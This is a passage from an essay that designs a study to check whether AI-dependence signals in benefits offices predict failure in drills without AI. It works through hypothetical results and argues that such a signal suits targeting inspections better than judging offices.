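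5. They test the predictions on those 200 offices, and compare them with predictions based only on staff numbers, turnover and how many people learned the job with AI.
6. The body then randomly assigns the offices to different changes, and a year later measures the signals and holds the drills again.

The thresholds have to be fixed in advance because it is easy to find a pattern by trying enough of them. Thirty possible signs with five thresholds each make 150 combinations. Even if none were related to the drill results, seven or eight would be expected to pass the usual test for statistical significance by chance. Google faced a much larger version of this problem because it chose from 50 million searches.

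The comparison in the fifth step matters because an agency already has its personnel records. If those records predict failure as well as the signal does, there's little reason to analyse anyone's conversations.

The last step is to test whether the signal works as a surrogate for institutional capacity. A third of the offices could have their staff decide some claims without AI every week, a third could require staff to give a written reason with every request to the assistant, and the rest could carry on as before. If the sign became rarer in both of the first two groups but only the practice group did better in the second drill, the signal would have failed the test. Every office would get some practice from the first drill, so the researchers should compare the groups with each other as well as with their own earlier results.

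However many users the pool covers, this study would have only 200 offices to test its predictions on. Suppose the results for disputed claims looked like this:

| | Failed the drill | Passed the drill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal predicted failure | 28 | 32 | 60 |
| Signal predicted success | 12 | 128 | 140 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

The signal detected 28 of the 40 failures, or 70 percent. With so few failures, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55 to 82 percent. The study would also have to continue with new offices and new models, because a threshold that worked for one generation of assistants might not work for the next. Its results would apply only to benefits offices, so hospitals, courts and utilities would need their own studies, with drills that don't put anyone in danger.

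### Where to look

Whether these imaginary results are good enough depends on how people use them. Suppose inspectors have time to visit 60 offices a year. If they visited the 60 with a warning signal, they would find 28 of the 40 that can't handle disputed claims without AI, compared with an expected 12 if they chose at random. A false alarm would use up a visit and some of the staff's time.

The same figures would be unacceptable if the signal were used as the final judgment on an office. If a government cut the budget of every office with a warning signal, it would punish 32 that could do the work. If it certified the other 140 as safe, 12 of them would fail when they lost their AI.

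An indicator can therefore be accurate enough to guide inspections even when basing a verdict on it would be unfair or dangerous. Its absolute values can be wrong, as long as it ranks offices well enough to show where problems are more likely. Inspectors should still choose some visits at random. Otherwise they would never find the offices with problems that the signal missed, and they might not notice if managers learned to keep the signal low.

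One reply to *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* lists slow responses to correctly identified failures as one way human oversight breaks down. An inspection should therefore set a date for another test and name someone with the authority to pay for training or extra staff.
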